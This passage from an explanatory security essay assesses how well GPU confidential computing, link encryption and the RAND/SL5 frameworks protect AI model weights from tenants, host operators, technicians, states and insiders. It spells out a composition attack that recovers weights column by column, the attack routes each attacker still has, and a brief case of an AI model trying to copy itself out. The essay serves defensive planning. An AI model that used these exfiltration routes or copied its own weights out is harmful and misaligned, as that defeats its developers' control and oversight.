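A CVM running a large model contains an operating system, NVIDIA's driver and libraries, PyTorch and a serving program. All of these handle plaintext or could get it, and a flaw in any of them could let an attacker in. Gu and colleagues point out that the CVM fully controls how the GPU is set up, so an attacker who takes over the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection. They cite a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's CVM technologies, and note that fixing them takes firmware and microcode updates.

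Customers can reduce this risk by running less software in the CVM and allowing only code that they have reviewed and signed. Attestation then shows that the approved software started up, but not that it is safe.

Reviewing each operation separately isn't enough either, because ordinary operations that are harmless individually can together reveal a model's weights. Suppose an attacker can't read a weight matrix $W$ but can make the GPU multiply it by a chosen vector and return the result, a multiplication that any language model has to do internally. If the vector has a 1 in its third position and zeros elsewhere, the result is the third column of $W$. If $W$ has 8,192 columns, 8,192 such requests would reveal every weight in it.

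The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft from a group working on defences against states, calls this a composition attack and suggests two countermeasures. The GPU's firmware could refuse any sequence of operations that the developer hasn't approved, or developers could fuse each job into a few large kernels and check that no combination of them can leak weights. Both are hard to combine with everyday research because people constantly change the code.

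### Whether the cipher is used correctly

A sound cipher can fail through careless use, as the flaws in IDE, the PCIe encryption standard, showed. Operators also have reason to worry about key rotation and NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's release notes listed key rotation as broken in some modes in 2025, and the company hasn't published how NVLink encryption uses nonces and keys.

The memory attacks don't carry over to the links, however. TEE.fail worked because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can record the ciphertexts of predictable values and recognize those values when they appear again. AES-GCM uses a fresh nonce for every message, so identical blocks of weights produce unrelated ciphertexts that an eavesdropper can't match this way.

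Nertney and Mandakolathur call repeated ciphertext on the PCIe bus "unacceptable" when they explain why PCIe traffic needs nonces. But the processor that the CVM depends on produces repeated ciphertext on its memory bus.

Processor makers chose deterministic encryption to cover more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 MB, while the server design protects up to a terabyte. Memory has to store nonces and tags for as long as it keeps the data, whereas a link can discard them after each message.

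Weights in a CVM's memory are still hard to recover with a dictionary. Each 16-byte AES block holds eight bf16 weights, so the eavesdropper would have to guess all eight at once. Keys are a better target, because the programs that use them produce predictable intermediate values.

### NVIDIA's threat model

In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur divide attacks on CC mode as follows.

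| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Software attacks | Sophisticated physical attacks |
| Basic physical attacks | Denial of service |
| Returning software to an older, flawed version | |
| Attacks on the cryptography | |
| Restoring old data or replaying messages | |

NVIDIA set a goal that interposers "on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". But NVIDIA doesn't encrypt DDR memory, which is the host processor's memory. Intel and AMD do, and both exclude interposers from what they undertake to stop, so the protection NVIDIA offers for DDR memory depends on two companies that don't offer it.

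Two months after the white paper, TEE.fail showed that the difference matters in practice. The attack is hard to call sophisticated, since the equipment cost less than $1,000 and the researchers describe it as within the reach of hobbyists. On PCIe, NVIDIA's goal looks sound, because AES-GCM leaves an interposer with only ciphertext and some information about size and timing.

NVIDIA doesn't define what counts as a sophisticated attack. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening a chip package to probe its internal connections or its HBM. They consider this difficult because modern packages have many dense layers and an attacker would probably destroy the chip.

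### Where a state operation falls

NVIDIA defines its scope by method of attack, and a state can use methods both inside and outside that scope. A state could look for flaws in CVM software, which is in scope, or recruit a technician to fit an interposer, which is in scope for NVIDIA but not for Intel or AMD. KU Leuven lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as realistic routes to a server's motherboard, and says the attack would leave no trace.

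A state could also open a GPU package, and nobody promises to prevent that. The risk of destroying the chip deters a state less than it deters a thief who has only one chance, because a state can buy the same GPU and practise on it. Thiergart and colleagues base their standard on an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, a million times the cost of the TEE.fail equipment.

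Other attacks do not require access to the server. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who altered the GPU's design during manufacturing could install a backdoor underneath every other protection. An attacker who stole NVIDIA's firmware signing key could write firmware that leaks weights but still loads normally.

A stolen model could be worth the expense of an attack, because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run it. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens with a finished model.

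A state operation therefore falls mostly outside what NVIDIA commits to stopping. Link encryption still helps because it prevents an attacker from reading data by recording the wires, which is the quietest and most repeatable method. This pushes the attacker towards stealing keys, recruiting people or opening chips.

### What each attacker can still do

The table assumes a Blackwell server with CC mode on and correct attestation checks.

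| Attacker | What link encryption stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Reading packets that a switch delivers to the wrong GPU, if only GPUs hold keys | Exploiting leftover data or flaws in how the server separates tenants |
| Someone who controls the host software | Reading weights in bounce buffers and on PCIe | Measuring sizes and timing, stopping the job, presenting forged attestation with a stolen key |
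| A technician with a recorder | Reading weights on PCIe and NVLink | Attacking the host's memory, recording unencrypted network cables |
| A state that can open chips | Collecting weights from board traces and PCIe connectors | Probing HBM, altering hardware before delivery, stealing signing keys, recruiting staff |
| An insider with access to the job | Nothing | Copying the weights with the permissions the job already has |

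For tenants, link encryption is mostly a second line of defence. Each tenant on a shared server already has separate GPUs, and the switches aren't supposed to connect one tenant's GPUs to another's.

Link encryption and the CVM together do the most good against attacks from host software. Without them, an administrator could copy a model by reading memory, with no equipment and little risk of being noticed. NVIDIA also blocks some other routes of attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that CC mode disables JTAG, a debugging connection that would otherwise also be useful to a technician.

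Unlike the other attackers, an insider benefits from the protection. Suppose an engineer at an AI company who is allowed to submit training jobs adds a few lines that send a copy of the weights to an outside address over TLS. The GPUs are genuine, the links are encrypted and the code runs inside the CVM with the customer's approval. The host operator might have noticed a model leaving an ordinary server, but here sees only encrypted traffic.

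Stopping this takes rules about what people can do and what code can run. Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights, forbid interactive coding on the machines that hold them, and run only signed code that has passed testing. They also class an AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider, though their first draft has no measures specifically for that case.

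### What RAND asks for

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand highly capable attackers, including states, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

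RAND treats confidential computing as one part of that defence. According to SecurityWeek's summary, RAND calls for isolated networks for training and research, and for hardware that can decrypt weights to run a model but never lets the decrypted weights leave. It estimates that the necessary measures could take five years. RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

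Current GPUs only partly meet the hardware requirement. CC mode stops the host from reading decrypted weights in the GPU, but approved software can copy them back to the CVM at any time, and from there to anywhere the CVM can reach.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, turned RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It published version 0.1 in March 2026 and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The people it thanks include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Verma of Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing.

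The draft requires encryption on links between AI chips, such as NVLink and UALink, inside a "Weight Enclave". The enclave is an isolated network in a single building for the machines that handle weights.

| What the draft asks of the chips | How far Blackwell meets it |
|---|---|
| Encrypt data on links between chips and detect changes | Supported within an eight-GPU server, without independent review; undocumented for 72-GPU racks |
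| Prove their identity with a key fused into the hardware | Met |
| Check one another's identity without relying on the host | Unknown, as NVIDIA hasn't published how GPUs identify each other |
| Control access to their own memory, whatever the host does | Not met, according to the draft, because Blackwell depends on the processor's trusted execution environment |
| Receive data encrypted at its origin and decrypt it only inside the chip | Not met, because the CVM handles the weights in plaintext |
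| Resist tampering wherever data is in plaintext | Not promised against sophisticated attacks |
| Run only signed code, in sequences that can't leak weights | Partly met; the GPU checks NVIDIA's firmware but not the customer's programs |

The draft says that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which goes too far because NVIDIA's includes basic ones. But the draft's larger criticism, that the GPU depends on the host processor, is well founded, and TEE.fail illustrates it best. If customers could encrypt weights directly for a particular GPU, a forged CVM report wouldn't help an attacker, because the CVM would never hold the weights in plaintext. Thiergart and colleagues point to a 2024 research design that works this way, with the host processor outside the trust boundary.

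Rubin doesn't obviously close this gap. NVIDIA claims encrypted links across all 72 GPUs in a rack, which would meet the interconnect requirement at a larger scale, but it also places the Vera processor inside the protected domain. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers take years to develop new security features, and list as an open question whether suitable chips will exist in time.

The draft also doesn't treat encryption alone as sufficient. Traffic that leaves the secure area has to run through hardened conduit with alarms even if it is encrypted. Connections between sites need two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The weights can be sent between sites over a network only if they fit within a strict limit on outgoing data.

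Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps how fast data can leave. This cap is the draft's main defense against attackers, including insiders, who get past everything else. RAND notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, so a low enough cap makes copying them very slow.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy a 140 GB model | Time to copy a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 1.6 days | 23 days |
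| 100 KB/s | 16 days | 231 days |
| 10 KB/s | 162 days | 6.3 years |

The draft does not settle the numbers, which involve a trade-off. At about four bytes per token, 10 KB/s carries 2,500 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid measured 11,137 tokens per second from one B200 running a small model, so a single busy GPU could produce more than four times what the cap allows. The draft suggests sending out only final results, without the model's intermediate reasoning. That could suit a company using a model for its own research, the draft's main case, but a public chatbot with millions of users would need far more bandwidth.
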